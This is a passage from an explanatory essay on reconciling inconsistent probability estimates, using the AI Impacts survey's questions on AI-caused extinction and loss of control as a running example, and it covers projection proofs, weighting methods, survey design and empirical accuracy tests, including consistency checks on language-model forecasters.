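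For the Brier score, the first part can be proved with a single triangle. Each possible outcome is a corner of the coherent region, and the Brier score is the squared distance from the estimates to the corner for the outcome that occurs. Let F be the incoherent estimates, G the nearest coherent point and V the corner for what happened. The angle at G, between the lines to F and V, must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step from G towards V would reach a point closer to F. That point would also be coherent, because the region is convex, which contradicts G being the nearest coherent point to F.

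In a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees at G, the lengths of the sides satisfy

FV² ≥ FG² + GV².

Replacing F with G therefore lowers the Brier score by at least FG², the squared distance between them. This holds for every corner V, so the improvement is certain before the outcome is known.

For other proper scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a measure built from the rule itself, called a Bregman divergence. Let s(1, x) be the penalty for an estimate of x if the event happens, and s(0, x) the penalty if it does not. Define

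φ(x) = −x·s(1, x) − (1 − x)·s(0, x),

which is the penalty that an honest forecaster expects, with its sign reversed. The divergence from y to x is

d(y, x) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

summed over the events. For the Brier score, φ(x) = x² − x, and the divergence works out as (y − x)². Under a proper scoring rule φ always curves upwards, and this is enough to prove a version of the triangle inequality above, d(V, G) ≤ d(V, F) − d(G, F). The penalty for any set of estimates equals its divergence from the outcome plus an amount that the forecaster can't affect, so the penalty falls too. Estimates of exactly 0 or 1 need a separate argument if the rule's penalties can be infinite.

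The second part follows from the definition of a proper scoring rule. Coherent estimates agree with some probability distribution, and a forecaster who believed that distribution would expect a strictly higher penalty from any other set of estimates. Any other set must therefore score worse in at least one outcome.

### Correcting the survey pair

When the parent is at 5% and the child is at 10%, the nearest point on the triangle has both at their average, 7.5%. The table gives the Brier scores before and after this correction, and after the two simpler repairs of lowering the child to 5% or raising the parent to 10%.

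| What happens | Parent 5%, child 10% | Both 7.5% | Both 5% | Both 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0125 | 0.01125 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Only the parent | 0.9125 | 0.86125 | 0.905 | 0.82 |
| Both | 1.7125 | 1.71125 | 1.805 | 1.62 |

Setting both probabilities to 7.5% beats the original pair in every row. Setting both to 5% does worse than the original if both events happen, and setting both to 10% does worse if neither does. The simpler repairs can still be right. If both events really had a 5% chance, for example, setting both to 5% would give the lowest expected score. But choosing 5% or 10% requires a reason to trust one answer more than the other, while the projection to 7.5% improves on the original even without such a reason.

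A different scoring rule leads to a different projection. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The nearest equal pair is then given by the geometric mean of the odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, and a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Their geometric mean is 1 to √(19 × 9), or about 1 to 13.1, which is a probability of 7.1%.

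Each projection is guaranteed to improve the forecast under its own score. Under the Brier score, an equal pair beats the original in every outcome only if it lies between about 7.47% and 7.90%, so 7.1% does not qualify. Under the logarithmic score, the range is about 7.07% to 7.53%. The value of 7.5% happens to fall in both ranges. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) shows that a natural compromise, choosing the projection with the best worst-case result across a family of measures, does not in general guarantee an improvement.

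The choice of score matters more when there is a third estimate. In the earlier example with an invented 2% for child B, the Brier projection gives 7.5% for the parent, 7.5% for child A and 0% for child B, the same result as non-negative reconciliation. The logarithmic projection, found by numerical search, gives about 7.8%, 6.5% and 1.3%. The logarithmic penalty for an event that happens grows without limit as its estimate approaches zero, so this projection never lowers a positive estimate to zero. That seems a good reason to prefer it for small probabilities of disaster.

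### What the guarantee leaves open

According to the survey answers, the most likely outcome by far is that neither event happens. In that case, the correction improves the Brier score by 0.00125, roughly the penalty for giving a 3.5% chance to something that does not happen. If AI causes the disaster without a loss of control, the correction improves the score by much more, 0.05125, even though the corrected probabilities imply that this outcome has no chance of happening.

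The correction also improves the pair's combined score, but not necessarily each number's score. If neither event happens, the child's score improves from 0.01 to 0.005625, but the parent's worsens from 0.0025 to 0.005625. If both happen, the parent's score improves and the child's worsens. So 7.5% is not guaranteed to be a better estimate of the total risk from AI than 5%.

*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) proves that no rule for changing one answer can guarantee that its expected Brier score won't get worse, unless the event is certain or impossible, because the original answer might have been right. If the parent's chance really is 5%, moving its estimate from 5% to 7.5% raises its expected score by 0.025², and only the child's estimate improves.

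Other measures of accuracy can get worse even for the set as a whole. In one of Kato's examples, exactly one of three labels applies, with true chances of 60%, 20% and 20%, and a forecaster estimates 60%, 60% and 10%. The Brier projection changes the estimates to 50%, 50% and 0%. The sum of the squared gaps from the true chances falls from 0.17 to 0.14, but the sum of the absolute gaps rises from 50 percentage points to 60.

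The theorem does not identify a single best answer either. Many coherent pairs beat the original in every outcome under the Brier score, with the parent from about 7.5% to just under 10% and the child from just over 5% to about 7.9%. For example, 9% for the parent and 6% for the child scores 0.0117, 0.8317 and 1.7117 in the three outcomes. That pair leaves a 3% chance of a disaster without a loss of control, so it is arguably more believable than 7.5% for both. The projection is special only because it changes the original answers least. By the second part of the theorem, no coherent pair can beat another in every outcome, so we can't use the scoring argument to choose among them.

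All of this assumes that the events are nested. Kotawala shows that projection can increase the expected error if outcomes sometimes break the assumed logical relation. If respondents to the AI Impacts survey blamed a loss of control on people and not on "AI advances", the child could happen without the parent, which adds the corner (0, 1). The region then becomes the whole square, so 5% and 10% are already coherent. If that fourth outcome occurred, changing both estimates to 7.5% would have raised the Brier score from 0.8125 to 0.86125. An analyst who doubts a logical relation can leave it out. The larger region may leave less to correct, but the guarantee then covers every outcome that the analyst considers possible.

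### Reconciling combinations of outcomes

The forecasting literature has its own method based on lists of possible outcomes. As Comiskey notes, forecasters have studied bounded and discrete quantities much less than continuous ones, and most methods for reconciling whole probability distributions assume that a quantity can take any value. *Discrete forecast reconciliation* (Zhang, Panagiotelis and Kang, 2023) deals with small counts, such as crimes in one part of Washington, D.C. Ordinary reconciliation usually turns forecasts of such counts into fractions, and rounding them can undo the reconciliation. For example, 0.4 and 0.4 add up to 0.8, but the three numbers round to 0, 0 and 1, which no longer add up.

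Their method reconciles the probabilities of combinations of outcomes instead of one estimate per event. Two yes-or-no series and their total have 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, but the total equals the sum of the two series in only four of them. If a forecaster predicts each series separately and combines the forecasts as if they were independent, the eight impossible combinations also get some probability. Discrete forecast reconciliation moves that probability to the possible ones. A matrix, A, records what share of each impossible combination's probability goes to each possible combination. The shares lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so the result is always a probability distribution. To keep the problem manageable, Zhang and colleagues let probability move only to the nearest possible combinations, where distance is the number of units the counts have to change.

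The same idea works for the survey pair. Treating 5% and 10% as independent gives these probabilities:

| Combination | Probability |
|---|---|
| Neither happens | 95% × 90% = 85.5% |
| Only the parent | 5% × 90% = 4.5% |
| Both | 5% × 10% = 0.5% |
| Only the child (impossible) | 95% × 10% = 9.5% |

Changing one outcome turns the impossible combination, the child event without the parent, into either "neither" or "both", so its 9.5% has to be divided between those two. If all of it goes to "neither", the parent stays at 5% and the child falls to 0.5%. If all of it goes to "both", the parent rises to 14.5% and the child stays at 10%. An even division puts the parent at 9.75% and the child at 5.25%. All of these pairs are coherent, and the original two estimates give no reason to prefer any of them.

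Zhang and colleagues choose the shares that would have given the best average Brier score in the past. In their simplest simulation, with two yes-or-no series and a total, they trained the matrix on 300 earlier forecasts and their outcomes. With a record this long, the method can estimate things that a projection cannot, such as how strongly the series move together. It improved the forecasts of the total and of the combinations but made those for the two separate series slightly worse. For human extinction, there are no earlier cases to show how to divide the 9.5%.

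An alternative called conditioning needs no training. *Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* describes it as taking a slice of the incoherent distribution. The forecaster discards the impossible combinations and scales up the rest until they sum to 100%. For the survey pair, this means dividing the remaining probabilities by 90.5%, which gives 5.5% for the parent and 0.55% for the child, loss of control. The child's estimate falls this far from its original 10% mainly because the calculation treats the two events as independent, which nested events never are unless one of them is certain or impossible.

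## Which estimate should move, and when should the question be asked again?

When a child's estimate is higher than its parent's, the two cannot both be right, but probability theory does not show which one is wrong. The statistician L. J. Savage complained in 1954 that the theory helps people detect their inconsistencies but gives no guidance on removing them. He added that in practice people give up the opinions they are less sure of. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978) quote his complaint in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* and try to answer it. Any answer needs some measure of how much to trust each estimate, and the corrected estimates depend heavily on that measure.

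### Weighting the survey means

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean was 16.2% for the general question (the parent) and 19.4% for the control question (the child). One measure of trust is sampling precision, which is 1 divided by the squared standard error. Twice as many people answered the general question, and their answers varied less, so its mean has a standard error of 0.63 points, compared with 1.01 for the control question. The precisions are 2.50 and 0.98, and the weighted average is

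(2.50 × 16.2% + 0.98 × 19.4%) / (2.50 + 0.98) = 17.1%.

Both estimates become 17.1%, so the parent rises by 0.9 points and the child falls by 2.3.

This correction is sensible if the means conflict only because of chance in who answered which question. But chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, so something else probably contributed. Sampling precision can't show what that was, because it measures only how close each mean is to the one that all such researchers would give. If every researcher had answered, the standard errors would be zero, but a misleading question would still have produced a misleading mean.

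A bias that affects both questions equally is harder still to detect. If everyone's answers to both questions are 10 points too high, the gap remains 3.2 points, and the weighted average is 10 points too high even though its standard error is only about 0.5. This could have happened here, because only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and Grace and colleagues report that those who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher numbers. If such people were also more likely to take part, both means are too high, and reconciling them would not correct this.

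The weights can at least account for biases that differ between the questions. Suppose the wording of each question typically shifts its mean by 5 points, in an unknown direction. The squared standard errors each increase by 25, to about 25.4 and 26.0. The weights are then almost equal, and the corrected estimate is 17.8%. Doubling the number of respondents would then make almost no difference.

An analyst may also have a view about the direction of the bias. The table shows how much the answer depends on such views.

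| Assumption | General question | Control question |
|---|---|---|
| None (published means) | 16.2% | 19.4% |
| The only errors are from sampling | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| Wording also shifts each mean by about 5 points | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| The general mean is exactly right | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| The control mean is exactly right | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| The control mean is 4 points too high | 16.2% | 15.4% |
| The general mean is 4 points too low | 20.2% | 19.4% |

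In the last two rows, removing the suspected bias makes the pair coherent. It also leaves some probability for routes other than a loss of control, which setting the two estimates equal would not. The psychological evidence supports both rows, because naming a cause can raise the estimate for a child, and failing to think of that cause can lower the estimate for its parent. But the total risk is 16.2% in one row and 20.2% in the other, and the published answers do not show which is nearer the truth.

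### Asking people how sure they are

Respondents can supply the weights themselves. Lindley and his colleagues asked a man for the probabilities that he would die of cancer, heart disease, a stroke, another natural cause or an unnatural one. His answers added up to 83%. With equal weights, each would rise by 3.4 points to bring the total to 100%. They then asked him for a range around each number and gave less weight to the numbers with wider ranges, so these moved further.

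The same method works for a parent and child. Suppose someone gives the parent 5%, with a range of 3% to 7%, and the child 10%, with a range of 4% to 16%. The child's range is three times as wide, so its variance is nine times as large, and the child's estimate moves nine tenths of the gap between them. Both estimates become 5.5%, whereas equal weights would make them 7.5%.

Lindley and colleagues connect precision with stability, meaning how little an estimate would change on further reflection. Most people would stay close to 50% for a coin landing heads, but they might revise their estimate several times for a thumbtack landing on its head. Brown and Lindley (1978), in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, consider basing the whole correction on stability, although they say the rationale is not yet fully developed. The main weakness of this approach is that a stable opinion can be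 wrong. A researcher who has said "5%" for years may give a narrow range out of habit.

### What the judge believes and what a reader should believe

Lindley and colleagues distinguish three things: what actually happens, the coherent probabilities that a judge would give if they could express their beliefs without error, and the numbers that the judge states. They compare the stated numbers to a surveyor's measurements of angles and distances, which often conflict because of small errors. The surveyor estimates the true values by using the laws of geometry, which those values must satisfy.

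Their internal approach estimates the judge's underlying probabilities from the stated ones. The external approach is for an outside observer who wants to know whether the event will happen, and who treats the judge's numbers as evidence. Both use Bayes' theorem. If π stands for the underlying probabilities, q for the stated ones and A for the event, the two approaches calculate

p(π | q) ∝ p(q | π) p(π) (internal)

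p(A | q) ∝ p(q | A) p(A) (external)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The internal approach needs a view of how accurately the judge reports their beliefs. The external approach also needs a view of how well those beliefs track the world.

In one example from Lindley and colleagues, a judge gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 30% chance of not happening. The second number implies a 70% chance that it happens. Lindley and colleagues average 60% and 70% on the scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because they think errors in people's estimates are more even on that scale. The log-odds are 0.41 and 0.85, and their average, 0.63, corresponds to 65%. This internal answer assumes that the two statements are equally reliable and that the observer has no strong prior view of what the judge believes.

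For the external answer, suppose the observer starts at 50% and believes that the judge's log-odds tend to be around 1 (a probability of 73%) when the event is going to happen and around −1 (27%) when it is not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The judge's two statements are then about 3.4 times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it is not. The observer's odds rise from 1:1 to 3.4:1, or a probability of 77%. This is higher than anything the judge said because the observer regards the judge as well informed but cautious.

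An observer can also adjust a forecast downwards. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) mentions a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on days when it rains only 20% of the time. Someone using these forecasts might do best to read 30% as 20%.

For AI risk, the two approaches can give very different answers. Suppose a reader starts with a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and thinks researchers would be twice as likely to give answers as high as the survey's if it will. The reader's odds double from 1:99 to 2:99, or about 2%. The internal answer might still be 17%, because it describes what the researchers believe. The factor of two is invented, and there is no record of past extinctions to estimate it from. The internal approach is therefore more practical here, though it addresses a narrower question.

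The internal approach can also make a corrected number look too reliable. In another example from the same paper, a judge gives a 70% chance to an energy crisis. The judge also gives it a 50% chance if solar technology improves and an 80% chance if it does not, with even odds of improvement. These last three answers imply a 65% chance of a crisis, and reconciling that with the original 70% gives 67%. If the errors in the judge's answers are independent, the result is three times as precise as the original estimate. But a judge who thinks about the same few considerations for every question has not really provided several measurements, so the errors may be correlated. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the result is still 67%, but it is only one and a half times as precise as the original.

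### Objections to the Bayesian approach

The first objection Lindley and colleagues discuss is that their method assumes a perfectly coherent investigator, even though the method is needed because people are incoherent. If the investigator's views also conflict, someone must reconcile those first, and so on without end. They reply that the chain has to stop somewhere, and that a person with time, paper and a pencil can often find their own mistakes.

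A more practical objection is that the method needs inputs few people could provide. An investigator must describe how a judge's statements relate to their beliefs and, for the external approach, how those beliefs relate to the truth. Lindley and colleagues admit nobody had yet shown this was possible for difficult problems. It might be easier to tell the judge about the conflict and let them resolve it. Lindley and colleagues accept that this would often work, but think a model shows what information the judge needs.

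The statistician Simon French suggested another problem to Lindley and colleagues. An investigator's opinion of a judge may depend on the investigator's own view of the event, for example if the two have usually agreed in the past. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous may trust worried experts more, and would then count their own opinion twice. Lindley and colleagues say their model allows for some of this, and that information shared by the investigator and the judge may explain the rest.

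The assumption that respondents have coherent underlying beliefs may also be wrong. If support theory is right that people can judge the same event more or less likely depending on how it is described, a respondent may have no single underlying probability for a method to recover. The surveyor analogy then fails, because the distance between two trees does not depend on how the surveyor describes them.

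*Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability* (Nau, 1981) offers a simpler calculation that treats imprecise answers as ranges. This avoids some of the difficult inputs but does not show which of two conflicting answers is more distorted by wording.

### Holding one estimate fixed

An analyst can also keep one estimate fixed and adjust only the others to make them consistent. *Optimal reconciliation with immutable forecasts* gives two reasons why businesses might want this. Several case studies found that reconciliation made the forecast of the total less accurate, and the total is often what managers care about most. Experts may also have adjusted some forecasts by hand, using information that the statistical model lacks.

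When two children form a partition of their parent, an analyst can fix any two of the three numbers, and the third follows by addition or subtraction. Fixing the parent at 5% and the second child at 2% puts the first child at 3%. But this method can't resolve a conflict between the two fixed numbers. Fixing the parent at 5% and the first child at 10% would put the second child at minus 5%.

In terms of weights, fixing an estimate means treating its error as zero, which is hard to defend for any survey estimate of human extinction. Fixing an estimate is more reasonable when a report has to agree with a figure someone else has published, as long as the report gives this as the reason for not moving it. Fixing the parent also gives up projection's guarantee of a better Brier score.

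### Averaging first or repairing first

When the same people estimate both events, an analyst can average their answers and then make the average consistent, or make each person's answers consistent and then average them. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* when the two orders give the same result. In his example, Amira gives a 50% chance that the next flu pandemic comes in 2019 and a 10% chance that it does not. Benito gives 20% and 60%.

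One repair adds the same amount to both of a person's numbers so that they sum to 100%. Amira's probability for 2019 becomes 70% and Benito's 30%, with an average of 50%. Averaging first gives 35% for each outcome, which the repair raises to 50%, so the order of averaging and repairing does not matter. Multiplying both numbers by the same factor instead gives Amira 83% and Benito 25%, with an average of 54%, while averaging first still gives 50%. The order does not matter for this second repair if the analyst uses geometric averages, rescaled to sum to 100%.

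When a repair moves parent and child estimates to the nearest coherent pair, whether it is better to average experts' estimates before or after repairing them depends on the kind of error. Suppose two experts both believe that the parent and the child each have a 10% chance, but state this with random errors. One gives the parent 12% and the child 8%, and the other gives the parent 8% and the child 12%. Averaging first recovers 10% for both. Repairing first leaves the first expert's estimates unchanged and moves the second's to 10% for both, so the averages become 11% for the parent and 9% for the child. Repairing first pushes the averages apart because it corrects random errors only when they put the child above the parent.

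When someone has misread the question, asking them again is better than adjusting the estimates. Suppose ten people all give the parent 10%. Nine give the child 5%, and the tenth gives it 60%, having estimated the chance of the child if the parent happens. That person's real estimate for the child is 10% × 60% = 6%, so the averages should be 10% for the parent and 5.1% for the child. Averaging the answers before repairing them gives 10.25% for both events. Repairing each person's answers before averaging gives 12.5% for the parent and 8% for the child, which is closer overall but raises the parent by 2.5 points because of a mistake about the child.

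AI Impacts can make this choice for the general question and the "extremely bad" category of long-run outcomes, but not for the general and control questions, because it asked those of separate groups.

### Asking both questions and showing the conflict

A survey can ask each person for both the parent and the child estimates, point out any conflict, and invite them to change either answer. Brown and Lindley describe a similar procedure by Novick and Lindley for preferences. When two ways of measuring someone's preferences gave different curves, the researchers fitted a third curve between them and showed it to that person, who could judge whether it was plausible and change it.

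This prevents contradictions that people would reject if they noticed them, and it can reveal misreadings. Someone who sees that their 60% is higher than their 10% may realise that they have answered a conditional question. But the second answer is no longer independent of the first. A respondent who has written 5% for the parent may lower the child from 10% to 5% because that is the easiest change. In the opposite order, the same person might have written 10% for both. Varying the order between respondents would show how often this happens, and saving the first answers would preserve evidence of the original conflict.

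Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts also had good reason to give the wordings to separate random groups, as they did for many topics, because this let them measure how much the wording affected the answers. If everyone had seen both extinction questions and made their answers agree, the averages might have looked more consistent, but the survey would not have shown that the wording mattered. A future survey could show some groups one question and another group both.

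### Asking for the child's share

In another design, forecasters estimate the parent first, and then the chance that the child happens if the parent does. Someone might put extinction from AI at 5%, and the chance that such an extinction would involve a loss of control at 70%. The child is then 5% × 70% = 3.5%. The child can never be above its parent, because the second estimate cannot exceed 100%.

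This hides any disagreement between the calculated 3.5% and what the person would have said if asked directly. Brown and Lindley call it naive to collect only the minimum number of answers, because the incoherence then "never surfaces". In their example, a US defence official needed to know how many Soviet soldiers were in Eastern Europe in 1977. The official could multiply a 1976 figure by the growth since then, or divide the number in one part of Poland by that area's share of the total. The two methods gave quite different answers, but someone who used only one would have had a coherent estimate and wouldn't have known about the disagreement.

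Any error in the parent estimate also carries over to the child estimate. If the parent should be 20% instead of 5%, a share of 70% makes the child 14% instead of 3.5%. People who forgot about loss of control when they estimated the parent would therefore understate both risks.

Lindley and colleagues avoid some of this by asking for all three numbers. In their example, a man says he has a 40% chance of developing cancer, a 70% chance of dying of it if he does, and, when asked directly, a 35% chance of dying of cancer. The first two answers imply 28%. They give this calculated figure more weight than the direct answer because multiplying by numbers below 1 shrinks the errors in the answers. The reconciled estimate is 31%. Their calculation assumes equal and independent errors, and they suggest using log-odds instead when the probabilities are small, as they are for extinction.

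An analyst should also multiply each person's answers before summarising them. Suppose three people give the parent event probabilities of 2%, 5% and 40%, and put the child's share of that probability at 70%, 20% and 90%. Multiplying the median parent estimate (5%) by the median share (70%) gives 3.5%. But the three people's own estimates for the child are 1.4%, 1% and 36%, with a median of 1.4%.

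### Requiring answers to sum to 100%

A third design requires the answers to sum to 100%, as AI Impacts did for its question about long-run outcomes. An extinction question could use three boxes: neither extinction nor severe disempowerment, either outcome through loss of control, and either outcome by another route. The parent estimate is the sum of the last two boxes, so it can't be smaller than either. This design also gives an estimate for the other routes, which an analyst would otherwise have to invent.

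Requiring estimates to total 100% hides how far from that total people's separate judgments would have been. The five estimates from the man who was asked about his causes of death fell 17 points short, which suggests that he had not considered them together. If the form had required 100%, he would have filled the gap somehow, and his answers would have looked as careful as anyone else's.

Using three boxes can also introduce a bias. Suppose someone believes that the boxes should contain 95%, 3.5% and 1.5%, but their answers are pulled a quarter of the way towards an even split, as the decision analysts' were in Fox and Clemen's experiment. They would write about 80%, 11% and 9.5%. The last two boxes put the total risk at about 20%, four times the 5% they believe. A yes-or-no question would pull the same person to about 16%. The three answers are coherent, but they put the total risk further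 from the person's belief than the yes-or-no answer does.

The requirement applies only within one question. The AI Impacts survey could have prevented the conflict between "extremely bad" outcomes and extinction or disempowerment only by putting both in the same set of boxes.

### A sequence of decisions

An analyst who finds a child above its parent can work through these steps in order.

1. **Check containment.** Read the exact wordings and look for a way that the child could happen without the parent. If respondents could reasonably have understood the questions in that way, clarify the wording before changing any numbers. For the AI Impacts pair, this means asking whether people count a loss of control as something that "AI advances" cause.
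2. **Check who answered.** If the same people answered both questions, compare each person's two answers. If separate groups answered, find out whether the survey assigned them at random. Two groups with different expertise may simply disagree, and averaging their answers would hide that.
3. **Test for noise.** Compare the gap between the means with its standard error, since medians of round numbers jump too easily. If the gap is less than about two standard errors, chance is a plausible explanation and sampling precision gives reasonable weights. A larger gap, like the one in the 2023 survey, suggests a problem with the questions or with how people understood them.
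4. **Ask again if possible.** Show respondents their conflicting answers, or give new random groups clearer wordings. This is most worthwhile when reasonable weights lead to different decisions. If a policy would be the same at 16% and 20%, a new survey may not be worth the cost.
5. **Otherwise, adjust the numbers and publish both versions.** Remove any bias for which there is separate evidence, then divide the remaining conflict using stated weights. With equal weights, the 2023 results would read "general question 16.2%, adjusted to 17.8%; control question 19.4%, adjusted to 17.8%". Readers who trust one question more can then redo the calculation, and they can still see the 3.2-point gap, which is evidence about the questions themselves.

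## Do estimates become more accurate when they are made consistent?

Replacing incoherent estimates with the nearest coherent set always improves their combined Brier score. The proof doesn't establish how large the improvement will be, or guarantee that each estimate will become more accurate or that the set will score better on every other measure of accuracy. Researchers can only find these things out by scoring forecasts of events whose outcomes they know.

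### Business forecasts

Tourist boards and shops can run this test most easily, because new outcomes arrive every month or quarter. The results are good overall but uneven. MinT beat a newer method on Australian tourism but not on Walmart sales. In several case studies, reconciliation made the forecast of the total less accurate.

For example, suppose the forecast of a total has a typical error of 1 unit, because totals tend to be smooth, while the forecasts of its two parts each have a typical error of 4 units. The errors are independent and average zero. After reconciliation with equal weights, each part's error includes a third of the other part's original error, and the total's error includes a third of each part's.

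| Typical error | Total | Each part |
|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 1 | 4 |
| Equal weights | 2 | 3 |
| MinT with the correct error sizes | 0.98 | 2.87 |

Equal weights reduce the combined squared error by a third, from 33 to 22, but double the typical error of the total. MinT improves all three forecasts because it weights them using past errors, which were small for the total, and so barely changes the total. Without a record of past errors, an analyst can still lower the combined error, but may make the best forecast in the set less accurate.

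### Repairing people's estimates

Predd and colleagues tested their fast version of the coherent approximation principle on five panels. Forty-seven business students forecast share prices, 31 students forecast economic indicators, groups of 29 and 36 basketball fans each forecast a Houston Rockets game, and 17 Houston homeowners forecast local property prices and pollution. Each person gave 34 probabilities, 10 for simple events and 24 for combinations such as "A and B". The table shows the average Brier score per estimate.

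| Panel | Original answers | Each person's answers repaired | Panel averaged without repair | Panel combined and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economy | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| First game | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Second game | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Repairing each person's answers separately lowered the score by 9% to 19%. Averaging answers across people without repairing them did better in four of the five panels. Repairing the averaged answers lowered the score by another 3% to 14%. The largest of these further reductions came in the share price panel, whose questions covered three times as many basic events as those in the other panels. Fewer people answered the same question there, so each average combined fewer answers.

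Some improvement in the Brier score was guaranteed, so only the size of the improvement is informative. Predd and colleagues also used a measure that was not guaranteed to improve: the average probability people gave to events that happened, minus the average they gave to events that did not. Repairing each person's answers widened this gap in every panel (from 12.9 to 21.0 percentage points for the homeowners, for example), which is better evidence that the repaired estimates contained more information. Combining the panel as well narrowed the gap again in four of the five cases, even though the Brier score kept improving.

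However, the original estimates were inaccurate. Anyone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, and members of the share price and Houston panels did worse than this on average, both before and after repair.

The same group published the method in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), which stresses that, besides improving accuracy, the method lets experts skip questions they feel unqualified to answer. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, which reports a later experiment, also found that making estimates consistent improved accuracy throughout.

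In a similar test, 50 British intelligence analysts estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four tribes in a fictional region, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about the person. The four probabilities should sum to 100%, but the sums averaged 154% among analysts who worked in their own way and 177% among those who followed a standard technique for comparing hypotheses. The correct answers came from Bayes' theorem, assuming that the 12 facts were independent within each tribe. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to sum to 100% cut the average error from 23 percentage points to 15, and averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9.

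The repair reduced the analysts' error by about a third, but it did about the same for random numbers. When the researchers generated the four probabilities at random and repaired them, the average error fell from 33 points to 21. Most of the gain came from removing an obvious excess in the total. The analysts were poor at judging which tribes were more likely than others, and subtracting the same amount from all four numbers doesn't help with that.

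AI surveys may not see similar gains in accuracy. The AI Impacts means of 16.2% and 19.4% are much closer to coherence than answers that total 154%, and Predd and colleagues' questions had many more logical links per person. Making estimates consistent can remove less error when there is only one link and the conflict is small.

### Giving coherent people more weight

An analyst can also use incoherence as a clue about whom to trust. The usual measure is the distance, d, between a person's answers and the nearest coherent set. One common formula then gives that person a weight of

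w = e^(−βd),

where β sets how harshly the analyst penalises incoherence. If β is 5, someone with perfectly coherent answers has a weight of 1. Someone who puts a parent at 10% and its child at 60%, perhaps after reading the child question as a conditional one, is 0.35 from coherence and has a weight of 0.17.

The largest test, reported in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011), used almost half a million estimates from about 16,000 people on events related to the 2008 US presidential election. Estimates that had been made consistent were significantly more accurate when people were weighted by their likely credibility than when they were not. With so many estimates, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The estimates also all concerned one election, so a single surprise could have made thousands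 of them right or wrong together.

Karvetski and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, report an improvement in accuracy of up to 30% over a simple average. That figure combines the effects of making each person's answers consistent and giving some people more weight than others. In two experiments, 58 psychology students gave probabilities for four related statements on each of 60 topics. For one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was.

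Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, separated the effect of weighting from that of repair by repairing all the answers first and then comparing weighted with unweighted averages. Weighting alone reduced the average absolute error by up to 21.4%. This was the best of many cases, and it used simulated groups of 100 people, drawn repeatedly from the original students, and a formula that relied almost entirely on the most coherent of them.

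In one experiment, the students judged the four statements about a topic in succession. In the other, they went through all the other topics before returning to the same one, and weighting helped more. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will give that statement a probability near 100%, Aldrin near 0% and "one or the other" near 100%, however long the gap, because true answers are always coherent. A guesser has to remember earlier guesses to stay consistent, which is easier when the questions are asked together, so coherence is a better sign of knowledge when they are spaced apart.

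Collins and colleagues also tried weighting people by their coherence on the *other* 59 topics. This improved accuracy only slightly when the related statements were far apart, and almost not at all when they were together. Coherence on a question was mainly a sign that the person knew the answer to it.

There is some evidence of a more general link between coherence and accuracy. Collins and colleagues note that superforecasters, the most accurate 2% of forecasters in a large geopolitical tournament, do better than other forecasters on tests of logical coherence. Several studies from the 1980s and 1990s found no consistent relationship, but Collins and colleagues argue that those studies were too small to detect one and measured coherence in a way that let opposite errors cancel. Even if the link is real, it may exist because careful people do well at both tasks, and correcting a careless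 person's arithmetic would not give them a superforecaster's knowledge of politics.

For the intelligence analysts, a plain average of repaired answers was slightly more accurate than a weighted one. Every analyst had the same 12 facts, so perhaps none knew much more than the others.

The usual formula also causes a problem for AI risk forecasts because it measures incoherence in percentage points. Suppose two researchers both make the child twice as likely as the parent, one with 1% and 2% and the other with 20% and 40%. With β at 5, their weights are 0.97 and 0.49. After repair, the first has 1.5% for both events and the second has 30%. The simple average is 15.8%, and the weighted average is 11.1%. The weighting lowers the estimated risk by almost a third, only because small probabilities can't be far apart. A researcher who answers 0% to everything would also get full weight. Measuring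 incoherence in log-odds would treat the two researchers more equally, but it would penalise small differences between tiny probabilities.

### Language models that forecast

Language models can answer thousands of related questions without remembering what they said before, which makes them convenient for studying coherence. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasters built on eight models, using questions taken from prediction websites or generated from news articles. They checked the forecasts against ten logical rules and compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score once the outcomes were known.

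Across all ten rules combined, forecasters with fewer violations were usually more accurate. The correlations were between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and on how Paleka and colleagues measured violations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures rose in perfect proportion, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The individual rules differed a great deal:

| Rule | Prediction websites | News articles |
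|---|---|---|
| A child is no likelier than its parent | 0.51 to 0.52 | 0.21 to 0.30 |
| An event and its opposite sum to 100% | 0.60 to 0.67 | −0.36 to −0.13 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.71 |

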